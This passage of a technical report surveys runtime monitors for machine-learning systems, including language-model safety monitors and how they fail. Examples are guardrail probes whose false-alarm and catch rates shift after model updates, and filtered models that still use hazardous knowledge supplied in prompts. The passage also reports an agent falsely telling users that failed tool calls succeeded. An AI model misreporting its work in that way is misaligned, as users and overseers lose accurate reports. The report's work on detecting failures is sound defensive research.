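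Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured the same weakness in monitors for chatbots, and tested novelty scores as a remedy. They trained a monitor on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, but kept seven kinds of bad behaviour out of the training data. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on familiar safe conversations, it caught 90.8 per cent of familiar failures but on average only 38.8 per cent of the new kinds. They then combined two scores:

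combined score = failure score + λ × novelty score

They made the weight λ as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar failures, so they needed no examples of new failures to choose it. With a novelty score that used both Mahalanobis distance and how poorly a language model predicted the text, average detection of the new kinds of failure rose to 45.7 per cent, but three of the seven kinds stayed below 3 per cent.

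The combined monitor raised many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. It flagged 98 per cent of safe conversations in Swahili, while the monitor trained only on failures flagged none. In a version that used only the Mahalanobis distance for novelty, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without reducing the detection of new failures. Developers can therefore correct such false alarms with a few examples, provided that they notice them and can change the reference set.

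The training data also help to explain a failure. With records of the TaxiNet images, the developers could have counted them by hour and cloud cover to confirm or rule out a shortage of clear afternoons, though it took the simulations to show that the shortage mattered. If the network had instead failed in a condition with thousands of training images, adding more of the same kind would probably not have helped, and the developers would have had to look for a fault in the labels or the model.

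Finally, anyone collecting failures needs to know which examples the model was trained on. The image classifier that misclassified 0.25 per cent of its training images was wrong on about 6 per cent of its test images. A team that unknowingly measured errors on training images would have found about one twenty-fourth of the true error rate and labelled conditions as safe based on that figure.

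## Language models with very large or undisclosed training data

A team that trains a runway detector can list every image it used. Large language models are trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and a company that deploys one often gets the model from a supplier that has not published the training data.

Developers also train these models in stages, so "in the training data" can mean several things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example instructions with good responses, and train it further on people's preferences between responses or, by reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models with fully public training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the size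 of each stage for one version:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, on selected text | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

The last stage strongly influences how the model behaves in conversation but supplies only about one token in 2,900. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole collection would include about five from that stage, so it would be a poor reference set for the model's behaviour.

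Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. A programming request in an odd format may be typical of the pretraining data but unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the problem is in following the instruction, so looking up facts will not help. Similarly, the chatbot monitor that Feng and colleagues tested missed most of the held-out failures, although its underlying model's pretraining data probably included several of those kinds of bad behaviour.

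Wang and colleagues call a stage's data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. For deployers, the pretraining data of commercial models is usually partially observable or unobservable.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Where the data are public, a monitor can look up what they contain. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. "To be or not to be" has six, which in alphabetical order are:

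1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Each occurrence of a phrase starts a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. "To be" starts suffixes 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the software only has to find the first and last suffixes that start with it. It does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion suffixes.

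The index stores the position of each suffix instead of a copy, so it needs only 7 bytes per token, including the text. Building it for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more compact index that has a public web interface and covers several large collections, including a 2025 web crawl.

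OLMoTrace uses the Infini-gram index to link a model's response to its training documents. It finds the longest passages that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. Tracing a typical response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, a response included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and a user could open the web pages that contained those words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output or that it supports the claim. A popular myth, for example, would match many documents. OLMoTrace helps a person investigate an answer, but it does not apply a threshold or raise alarms.

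### Deciding when an answer needs evidence

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, turn the counts into an alarm. They assume that a model knows little about names that are rare in its training data, and has no basis for a claim linking two names that never occur together there. The response to an alarm is to retrieve passages from Wikipedia and give them to the model. The method has five steps:

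1. Extract the names in the question and count each one in the pretraining data.
2. If the average count is below 1,000, retrieve three passages before the model answers.
3. After each sentence of the answer, use a small language model to extract its claims in the form "first name, relation, second name".
4. For each claim, count the stretches of 1,000 tokens in the pretraining data that contain both names.
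5. If any count is zero, search for the first name and the relation, then have the model write the sentence again with the retrieved passages.

One test question was "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" Without retrieval, the model gave the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and a made-up name for his mother. A rival method based on the model's internal signals rated the wrong director as a confident answer. With QuCo-RAG, the film's low count triggered a search, and the model correctly gave the director as Xawery Żuławski. Its next sentence gave his mother as Anna Żuławski. Her name and his never occur together in the data, so the software searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

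The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers to 1,000 questions of this kind, for three sizes of OLMo 2.

| Model size (parameters) | No retrieval | Best alternative method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 13 billion | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |

On a second set of questions, QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by 5 to 11 points. The co-occurrence check contributed more than the frequency check. For the smallest model, removing the co-occurrence check lowered the score from 32.7 to 27.6, while removing the frequency check lowered it to 30.2.

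Min and colleagues set both thresholds by judgment rather than from a false-alarm budget, which was acceptable because a needless search takes only a little time. Raising the frequency threshold from 1,000 to 10 million barely changed the score. Requiring 20 co-occurrences instead of one raised the score to 34.3, but also increased the number of searches per question from 2.6 to 3.2.

### How well counts predict errors

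Those scores measure the whole system, including the quality of the search, so they do not show how accurate the alarms are. Min and colleagues also report how often the smallest model was right without any retrieval, according to how common the names in the question were. Grouped into four bands, their figures are:

| Average count of the names | Questions | Right without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
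| 0 | 180 | 13% |
| 1 to 50 | 236 | 12% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 335 | 25% |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 25% |

The model makes more errors on rare names, but the error rate changes at around 50 occurrences, far below the threshold of 1,000. A monitor that rejected every question below the threshold would have stopped 614 errors, discarded 137 correct answers and let 187 errors through. The model was wrong on 82 per cent of the rejected questions and 75 per cent of the accepted ones, a small difference given that the monitor would have rejected three-quarters of all questions.

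The model correctly answered 23 questions whose names had a count of zero. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since the test includes questions such as which of two films came out first. Others may involve names that are spelled differently in the data.

The model was wrong on three quarters of the questions about common names. Many of these questions require combining two facts, so familiarity with the names is not enough. Frequency can also cause errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a common association from pretraining can override the evidence in a prompt. If a prompt describes a violinist called Michael Jordan and asks what he does for a living, the model may give the wrong profession because the training data link that name to basketball far more often than to music. A frequency check would not flag the error.

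Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested the premise directly on a model with 1.3 trillion tokens of public training data. They counted how often short phrases from each question and answer occurred in the data. For general-knowledge questions, a correctly answered question had a higher phrase count than a wrongly answered one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Very common answers were often wrong. The probability the model gave its own answer predicted correctness better than any count.

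Combining the counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. On one set of questions, a small decision tree's accuracy at spotting wrong answers rose from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, well within the variation between runs. On a harder set it rose from 58.8 to 72.7 per cent, although a simple cut-off on the probability reached 64.2 per cent. At least some of that gain came from catching outputs that consisted only of "Q:", where the model had copied the prompt's format instead of answering.

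The co-occurrence check has a different weakness, because two names can occur together for reasons unrelated to the claim. Min and colleagues used another language model to mark 385 false sentences in wrong answers, and found that the check caught 190 of them. In 123 of the 195 misses, the names occurred together but the answer gave the wrong relation between them, as when an answer calls someone's sister their mother.

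Adding a search for the exact phrase "first name, relation, second name" caught 305 of the 385, but it increased the number of searches by 39 to 51 per cent and improved the final score by only about two points. Many of the extra alarms were probably false, since ordinary wordings are often missing from even a huge collection. Zhang and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the five-token sequences in one set of questions occurred nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens.

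Rewording also affects names. If the data always mention "New York City" alongside some other name, but the answer uses "NYC", the count is zero and the monitor starts a needless search. Rewording does more harm when the aim is to find the source of an output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points lower at ranking the true source first. Every renamed variable breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many other documents.

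### Removing a topic from the training data

Developers sometimes filter dangerous subjects out of the training data so that the model never learns them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searched for words on a blocklist. The stricter version removed every document with at least two such words, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored those it classed as acceptable.

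The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge answers to specialist questions one at a time, and their general abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. They performed well on a further test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer. Adding a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of such text impaired the models' ability to use these passages.

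Filtering therefore changes what a monitor has to check. A model that learned the subject in pretraining can reveal it in response to a question alone, whereas a filtered model mostly needs the information to be supplied. The monitor must therefore check uploaded files, search results and other tool output as well as the user's question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to databases on sensitive subjects. The monitor would then also have to check who is asking.

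They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Monitoring for such tendencies has to continue as before.

Filtering also makes some counts misleading. If a monitor searches the unfiltered collection, a virus may appear thousands of times even though the model never saw those documents. Searching the filtered collection corrects this, but can also make harmless biology look unfamiliar. In the final training stage, the stricter filter removed 9.4 per cent of documents and the milder one 5.0 per cent, so the classifier rated as acceptable nearly half of what the stricter filter removed. A deployer can seldom allow for these effects. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much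 they removed.

### What a deployer can do without the data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A deployer can use the summary to identify languages or types of sources that are scarce in the training data, and test the model on them before relying on it. The summary cannot show how often a particular name appears or whether the model learned what its sources contained. For example, the table of OLMo 2's training stages is a summary of this kind, and it cannot be used to determine whether the model encountered *Polish-Russian War*.

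A model's pretraining data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cut-off date, so a monitor can search for evidence whenever a question concerns anything later. This rule can miss questions that mention no date, such as who currently holds an office. The model may also not know about events before the cut-off. People keep writing about an event for years, so the data are likely to cover the last months before the cut-off thinly. Fine-tuning may add a few facts from after the cut-off without making the model reliable on that period.

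Min and colleagues monitored models with undisclosed training data by using a public substitute, OLMo 2's pretraining data, arguing that large web collections overlap heavily. On the multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 26.4 to 50.0 per cent and GPT-5-chat from 50.1 to 59.7, compared with 35.9 and 51.0 for the best alternatives. These gains show that the substitute is useful for deciding when to search, but not that its counts match either model's own data, because retrieved evidence can help whatever the reason for the search. A public collection also has its own cut-off date and cannot show what a supplier licensed privately, filtered out or added in fine-tuning.

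The remaining option is to build a reference set from acceptable uses instead of trying to reconstruct the training data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. Three separate language encoders turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and the monitor scores a new prompt by its position relative to its neighbours in the reference set. The monitor doesn't need the model's training data or internal features, so it can work with a model that the deployer can reach only over the internet.

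With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive posts in one test, the monitor also flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 75 per cent for the best existing safety model. This comparison may overstate the monitor's advantage, because the harmless prompts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts were social media posts, so a monitor could do well by recognising the type of text. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 per cent fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on a test designed to measure them, which suggests that the monitor detects more than the type of text.

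A deployer can build a more specific reference set from its own tests by keeping only the prompts that the model answered correctly and setting some aside for calibration. Ordinary traffic is easier to collect, but it shows only what users ask, not whether the model answers correctly. If the model regularly gets one kind of invoice wrong, unchecked traffic will make that kind of invoice look normal. A checked set covers only the tasks the deployer tested, and its labels may stop being valid when the supplier updates the model.

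### Long outputs and tool use

Many novelty detectors designed for images assume the model chooses among a fixed list of classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that a language model usually has no such list, and uses information from individual tokens to detect unfamiliar text, such as a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of the next token as a classification, which lets them adapt the image methods. They report that this detects false output in reasoning tasks with strong accuracy, using a single response and without training a separate detector.

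Length is a particular problem for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an assistant used a tool that did not exist or told the user that a failed tool call had succeeded. Their basic monitor caught 0.6 per cent of these conversations, and adding a Mahalanobis distance raised this to only 2.7 per cent. Adding a score for how poorly a language model predicted the text did not help, because the score was averaged over the whole conversation. If 990 tokens score 5 and the ten containing the false claim score 50, the average rises only from 5 to 5.45, a difference that normal variation between conversations can easily hide.

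An agent can respond to an alarm in more ways than a landing system can. Wang and colleagues propose that it should diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose a response to match, and check the result. For example, it should search to answer a question about yesterday's news, use a calculator to multiply two 20-digit numbers, and pass some requests to a person. They support the proposal with argument and with existing systems that do parts of this, but they did not test a complete system. A single novelty score would not be enough to choose the response, because a recent event, an odd format and a harmless question in Swahili can all produce the same high score.

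## What goes wrong when data and monitor are specified separately

A company that deploys a supplier's language model usually has to set up its monitor without access to the training data. Something similar can happen inside one organisation if one team collects and cleans the data, another trains the model, and a third sets the alarm limits from a copy of the data that may be months old.

The table lists seven failures that can result. "Documented" means someone found the problem in a real dataset or system, "experiment" means researchers produced it deliberately, and "inferred" means it follows from how monitors work rather than from a reported case.

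| Failure | Symptom | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated domain differs from the collected data | Errors outside the domain without alarms | Count the training records that meet each stated condition | Documented |
| The reference set differs from the data that trained the model | Often none, sometimes needless alarms | Apply the monitor to exactly what the model received in training | Inferred |
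| The threshold stays the same after retraining | A sudden rise or fall in alarms | Score stored normal inputs with the new model | Experiment |
| Training and live code process inputs differently | Worse results in use than in tests | Send the same raw inputs through both | Documented for models, inferred for monitors |
| Nobody recorded a condition | None until it causes errors | Match each condition to a data field and a live sensor | Documented |
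| Rare or wrong records count as normal | Missed errors on similar inputs | Inspect the records that set each limit | Experiment, with a small effect |
| Alarms do not reach the people who collect data | The same alarms return after each retraining | Trace a sample of alarms to a decision about the data | Inferred |

### Runway images outside the approach cone

The clearest documented mismatch is in the public runway dataset from the landing experiments. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the dataset, did start from a domain. It defined a "generic landing approach cone" from aeronautical standards and used it to plan the images. Cappi and colleagues, in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), then made a cone of this kind the operational design domain of a landing system.

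Dario and colleagues found that only 64 per cent of the training images (7,868 of 12,212) were inside the cone. They say this illustrates how hard it is to work with a single definition of the domain, but they do not trace the cause.

Suppose a team had only the images and their flight data, and learned a range for each of the cone's six parameters by cutting off the most extreme 1 per cent of values. Together, the six ranges could reject at most 6 per cent of the images, or about 733. Even if all of those were outside the cone, the monitor would accept 3,611 of the 4,344 images outside it, or 83 per cent. A nearest-neighbour monitor would do no better, because every image outside the cone would itself count as a normal example.

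Dario and colleagues removed those images before training, so no faulty monitor resulted. The case shows that a dataset planned around a domain can still contain images that do not match it, but it does not show that such a mismatch has caused an accident.

The domain can also change between versions of a dataset. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes the new version's permitted positions as "similar but not equivalent" to the original ones.

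| Parameter | Cone in the landing experiments | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 0.15 to 5.6 km | 0.28 to 6.0 km |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to either side of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |

If a team trained on the new images but kept the old limits, the monitor would reject a descent at 4.5 degrees, which the new domain allows. It would also accept an aircraft 3.5 degrees to one side, which the new domain excludes. This is an inference from the two sets of limits, not a reported incident.

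Training data can also be narrower than the intended use. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a system for diagnosing cataracts that was over 98 per cent accurate in a pilot study but under 89 per cent accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. Counting training records would have given a warning only if someone had listed hospital type as a condition.

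### Night images that the data team deleted

Filtering can make the reference set differ from the data that trained the model. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, the 300 darkest are night scenes. If the monitor's developers set a lower brightness limit at the first percentile, only the darkest 100 images fall below it, and the monitor accepts the other 200 night scenes.

The data team then decides that 300 night images are too few to be useful, deletes them and has the model retrained, but nobody tells the monitor's developers. If live night scenes are about as dark as the deleted images, the old limit still accepts two thirds of them, although the model was retrained without night images. A new limit at the first percentile of the remaining images would reject all the live night scenes.

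| | Before the deletion | Afterwards, old limit | Afterwards, new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Night scenes among them | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Training images below the limit | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| Live night scenes accepted, out of 300 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The team cannot detect this problem from the alarm rate. If 3 per cent of live inputs are night scenes, the monitor with the old limit raises alarms on 1 per cent of inputs both before and after the deletion. The model's test accuracy may even improve if the team also removed night scenes from the test set. The team can detect the problem by applying the old limit to the current training set, where it should reject about 97 images but rejects none.

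Augmentation can cause the opposite problem. Training code often alters images at random, for instance by darkening or cropping them, to add variety. It usually does not save the altered versions. If the darkest stored image has a brightness of 0.2 and the code sometimes halves the brightness, the model also learns from images at 0.1. A monitor fitted to the stored files would reject a live image at 0.15, even though the model may handle it well. To avoid this, developers can save a sample of the images that the training code passes to the model and compute the limits from that sample.

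Both examples are inferences. The closest measurement is in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which reports tests of detectors with an intended false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The actual rate was 19.4 per cent when the detectors were calibrated on the training data and 10.0 per cent when they were calibrated on held-out data. The tests did not involve filtering, but they show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

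### Old thresholds on updated models

Retraining changes a model's internal features, so a threshold from the old model may not suit the new one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with monitors that flag harmful requests to a language model. Each monitor was a probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold.

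The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, nearly all between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. In nine other comparisons, mostly between versions that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the largest rise, the largest fall and a case with little change. The ranking score is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

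| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to instruction-following version | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo 2, last training stage | Rose by about 6% | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

The fall is the more dangerous change because operators would see fewer false alarms and might think the monitor had improved, when it was catching only half as many harmful prompts as before.

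A team that checked only the ranking score would have found nothing wrong, because that score never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the prompts stay in the same order, but all the harmless prompts just below the threshold now raise alarms. A team can detect this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. Shire and Kim also used 1,000 such prompts to reset the threshold in the first nine comparisons, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

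A new threshold is not enough if the probe can no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two language models. The ranking score fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of tests after fine-tuning, but in only 1 to 3 per cent after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Their score fell by that much in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes that predict whether the model will refuse a request. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the model but in a different form. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning.

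These experiments assume that someone updates the model and leaves the monitor unchanged. They show what happens in that case but not how often companies do this, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system. Berlin (2026), of the network company Cisco, writes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that in practice retraining tends to change a security model's scores, which "breaks downstream users of the model".

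Berlin solves this by releasing each model with a conversion from its raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale, 0.3 always corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. Users can then keep the same threshold while the conversion changes with each model. In a test on credit-card fraud, the 1 per cent setting produced an actual rate of 1.02 per cent.

### Different processing in training and use

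*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines training-serving skew as a difference between the values a model receives in training and in use. In its developer guidance, Google distinguishes schema skew, where the format or distribution of the inputs differs, from feature skew, where different code computes different values.

Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes a temperature is in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A range check catches this mismatch only some of the time. If the training temperatures ran from −10 to 35 degrees Celsius, a live reading of 86 degrees Fahrenheit would raise an alarm. But a reading of 20 degrees Fahrenheit, which is below freezing, would pass as 20 degrees Celsius.

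Processing can also disable a monitor completely. Suppose the training code adjusts every image to an average brightness of 0.5, but the monitor's developers set its limits using the unadjusted files. If the live monitor receives images after the same adjustment, their average brightness is always about 0.5, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even at night, and its logs would look like those of a monitor with no false alarms.

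The documented cases concern models rather than monitors. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Changing how the data entered the model solved the problem.

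They also cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, covering the US switch to a new system of diagnosis codes. In one in six diagnostic categories, the number of cases rose or fell by more than 20 per cent at the switch. Both examples show that a change in record-keeping can look like a change in patients, or harm a model even when the patients have not changed. Neither involves a runtime monitor, so they do not show whether one would have raised an alarm.

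Tests on stored data cannot find a fault that exists only in the live code. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a drill with such a bug. The faulty version passed its test on held-out data with a perfect ranking score. It then failed a shadow comparison, in which a new version runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its output. The scores differed by 0.61 on average, and the limit was 0.05. The drill used artificial data and a toy model designed to pass the first test, so it demonstrates the check but does not show how common such bugs are.

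*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends using the same code in training and in the live system, which prevents many of these errors. The shared code needs to include the monitor's calculations. Even then, live values can be out of date. A bank's training records may contain the exact number of payments in the past hour, while the live count is ten minutes old. The old count will usually be within the learned range, so a limit on the count alone will not reveal the delay.

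### Conditions missing from the records

The runway system's domain has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway must be visible, and the weather must be clear and the light good. For each image, the dataset gives the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting. Dario and colleagues therefore had to limit both their count and their domain monitor to the cone condition.

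So at most 64 per cent of the images could be inside the full domain, because some images within the cone may fail another condition. This probably matters little for the training images, which are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, where fog is unlikely. With photographs from real landings, nobody could tell from the records how many were taken in haze.

A team can find such gaps by writing each condition next to the data field that records it and the live sensor that measures it.

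This check will not reveal a condition that nobody thought to list. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model for finding hip fractures in X-rays that had learned to recognise the scanner's make and model and relied heavily on them. When researchers compared only images that matched on these and similar details, its performance dropped significantly. They could make this comparison because someone had recorded the scanner for each image. Without those records, a hospital that bought a new scanner would have had no way to connect it with the model's errors.

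Timing can also be a hidden condition. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the timing of a laboratory test order affected a model's predictions more than the test result did, for up to 86 per cent of tests. If a hospital began ordering one of those tests routinely for every patient, the predictions could change greatly, and a monitor that only checks the results against limits would raise no alarm.

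### Rare and wrong records that count as normal

A monitor's limits often depend on a few unusual records. Christensen and colleagues' kernel method for computing a domain from flight data counts how often each state occurred, but the count does not affect the boundary. A state that occurred once gets a kernel, just as one that occurred a thousand times does. This keeps rare but legitimate conditions in the domain, but it also lets a faulty record extend the domain.

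Isolated records get narrow kernels, so a single error does little damage, but errors that occur together can do more. If an altimeter was faulty for a whole flight, its wrong readings would lie close to one another and get kernels of ordinary width. Christensen and colleagues leave a related problem, a state that appears both inside and outside the domain, to the "surrounding data-management process". The monitor's quality therefore depends on that process, which another team may own.

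Only Guérin and colleagues have directly measured the effect on a monitor. In their experiment, leaving the model's own mistakes out of the reference set gave a small gain. The gain might be larger in a dataset where the model makes more mistakes.

Wrong labels can be harder to find than wrong measurements. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of US hospitals in which diagnoses of severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose 2.8-fold effectively overnight after new diagnosis codes and payment categories took effect. A model trained on records from both periods would learn two meanings of the same label. A monitor that compared patients' temperatures and blood tests with the training data would not detect the change.

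Retraining can also make a temporary fault count as normal. As Shankar and colleagues point out in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), many systems retrain on their latest live data and hold out a small part for validation. If the live data are corrupt, the validation data probably are too, so the retrained model passes validation. A team that refitted its monitor to the same data would also stop the alarms that should have exposed the fault.

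Letting the monitor update itself is risky for a similar reason. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports tests in which 1 per cent of inputs were abnormal and arrived in bursts. A detector that updated itself from its own decisions, without safeguards, did worse than a fixed one in all 96 settings.

People can inspect the records that matter most without going through the whole dataset. A box monitor with 128 neurons takes its limits for each class from at most 256 training images, one for each minimum and maximum. For the percentile limits on brightness, they can look at the images just inside and outside each limit. In the invented example, this check would have shown that the brightness limit ran through the middle of the night scenes.

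### Alarms that do not reach the data team

The data team might not have deleted the night images if it had known about the alarms. Out of every 10,000 live inputs, 100 raised an alarm, and all 100 were night scenes. From these alarms, the team would have learned that the system was operating at night, and it might have collected more night images instead of deleting the few it had.

The alarm log contained only the darkest third of the night scenes, because the other 200 were above the limit and raised no alarm. A team that collected new training data only from alarms would have had no examples of dusk or well-lit streets. The team would also need a random sample of the inputs that the monitor accepts.

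To check whether alarms reach the right people, someone can take 50 alarms from the previous month and look for a decision about each one. The data team might have added the input to the training set, ruled that the condition is outside the domain, or judged the alarm to be false. If most have no decision, the operators are probably dismissing them. That this failure happens is an inference, and it would be hard to document from outside because companies seldom publish how they handle alarms.

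### The sepsis alert of 2020

The best-known case of an alert that stopped suiting its patients is a model that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff of patients at risk of sepsis. The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. It attributes the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

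In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other hospital systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, using the same alert threshold throughout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
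| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the patients whose surgery was cancelled would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14 per cent. The total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, so more patients were triggering them. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, but note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when hospitals are short of staff.

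Different organisations chose the data and the threshold. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic trained the model with hospital billing codes as the measure of sepsis, while each hospital could choose the score that triggered an alert. At Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's own committee turned the model off. The case shows that a threshold can become unsuitable even when neither it nor the model has changed, and that a hospital may depend on its staff to find out.

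The sepsis case does not show that dividing the work caused the problem. A single team that had trained the model and set the threshold before 2020 would also have had no COVID-19 patients in its data. The sepsis model also predicts illness rather than monitoring another model, so the case is more informative about thresholds than about novelty detection.

Resetting the threshold might not have helped. The method that restored the false-alarm rate in the language-model experiments relied on stored prompts that were known to be harmless and stayed harmless after the update. The hospital had no equivalent set of COVID-19 patients known not to have sepsis. Staff could have raised the threshold until 9 per cent of patients triggered an alert, as before, but if more patients really were in danger, the new threshold would have missed some of them.

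## Who is responsible for keeping data and monitor consistent

In the sepsis case, one organisation supplied the model and another set the alert threshold. Responsibility can be split in the same way between two teams in one company. Interviews with practitioners suggest that the problem often starts before anyone sets a threshold, because nobody has written down what the training data should contain.

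### Why engineers struggle to specify data and monitors

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues held ten interviews about safety-critical machine learning. They recruited from five companies: a telecommunications firm, a carmaker, a developer of automatic driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a small firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. Two interviewees were university researchers with industry experience. Heyn and colleagues sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitoring into 17 challenges in six groups.

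| Group | Challenges | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| Little insight into the model's decisions | No access to internal values; no model of how the network fails; suppliers protecting their intellectual property | Monitor |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Unclear metrics and limits; unclear meaning of the model's confidence | Monitor |
| Missing guidelines for data selection | No link to requirements; undocumented habits; no test of completeness; no measure of variety | Both |
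| Overhead of monitoring | Limited computing power; timing; fewer correct detections | Monitor |
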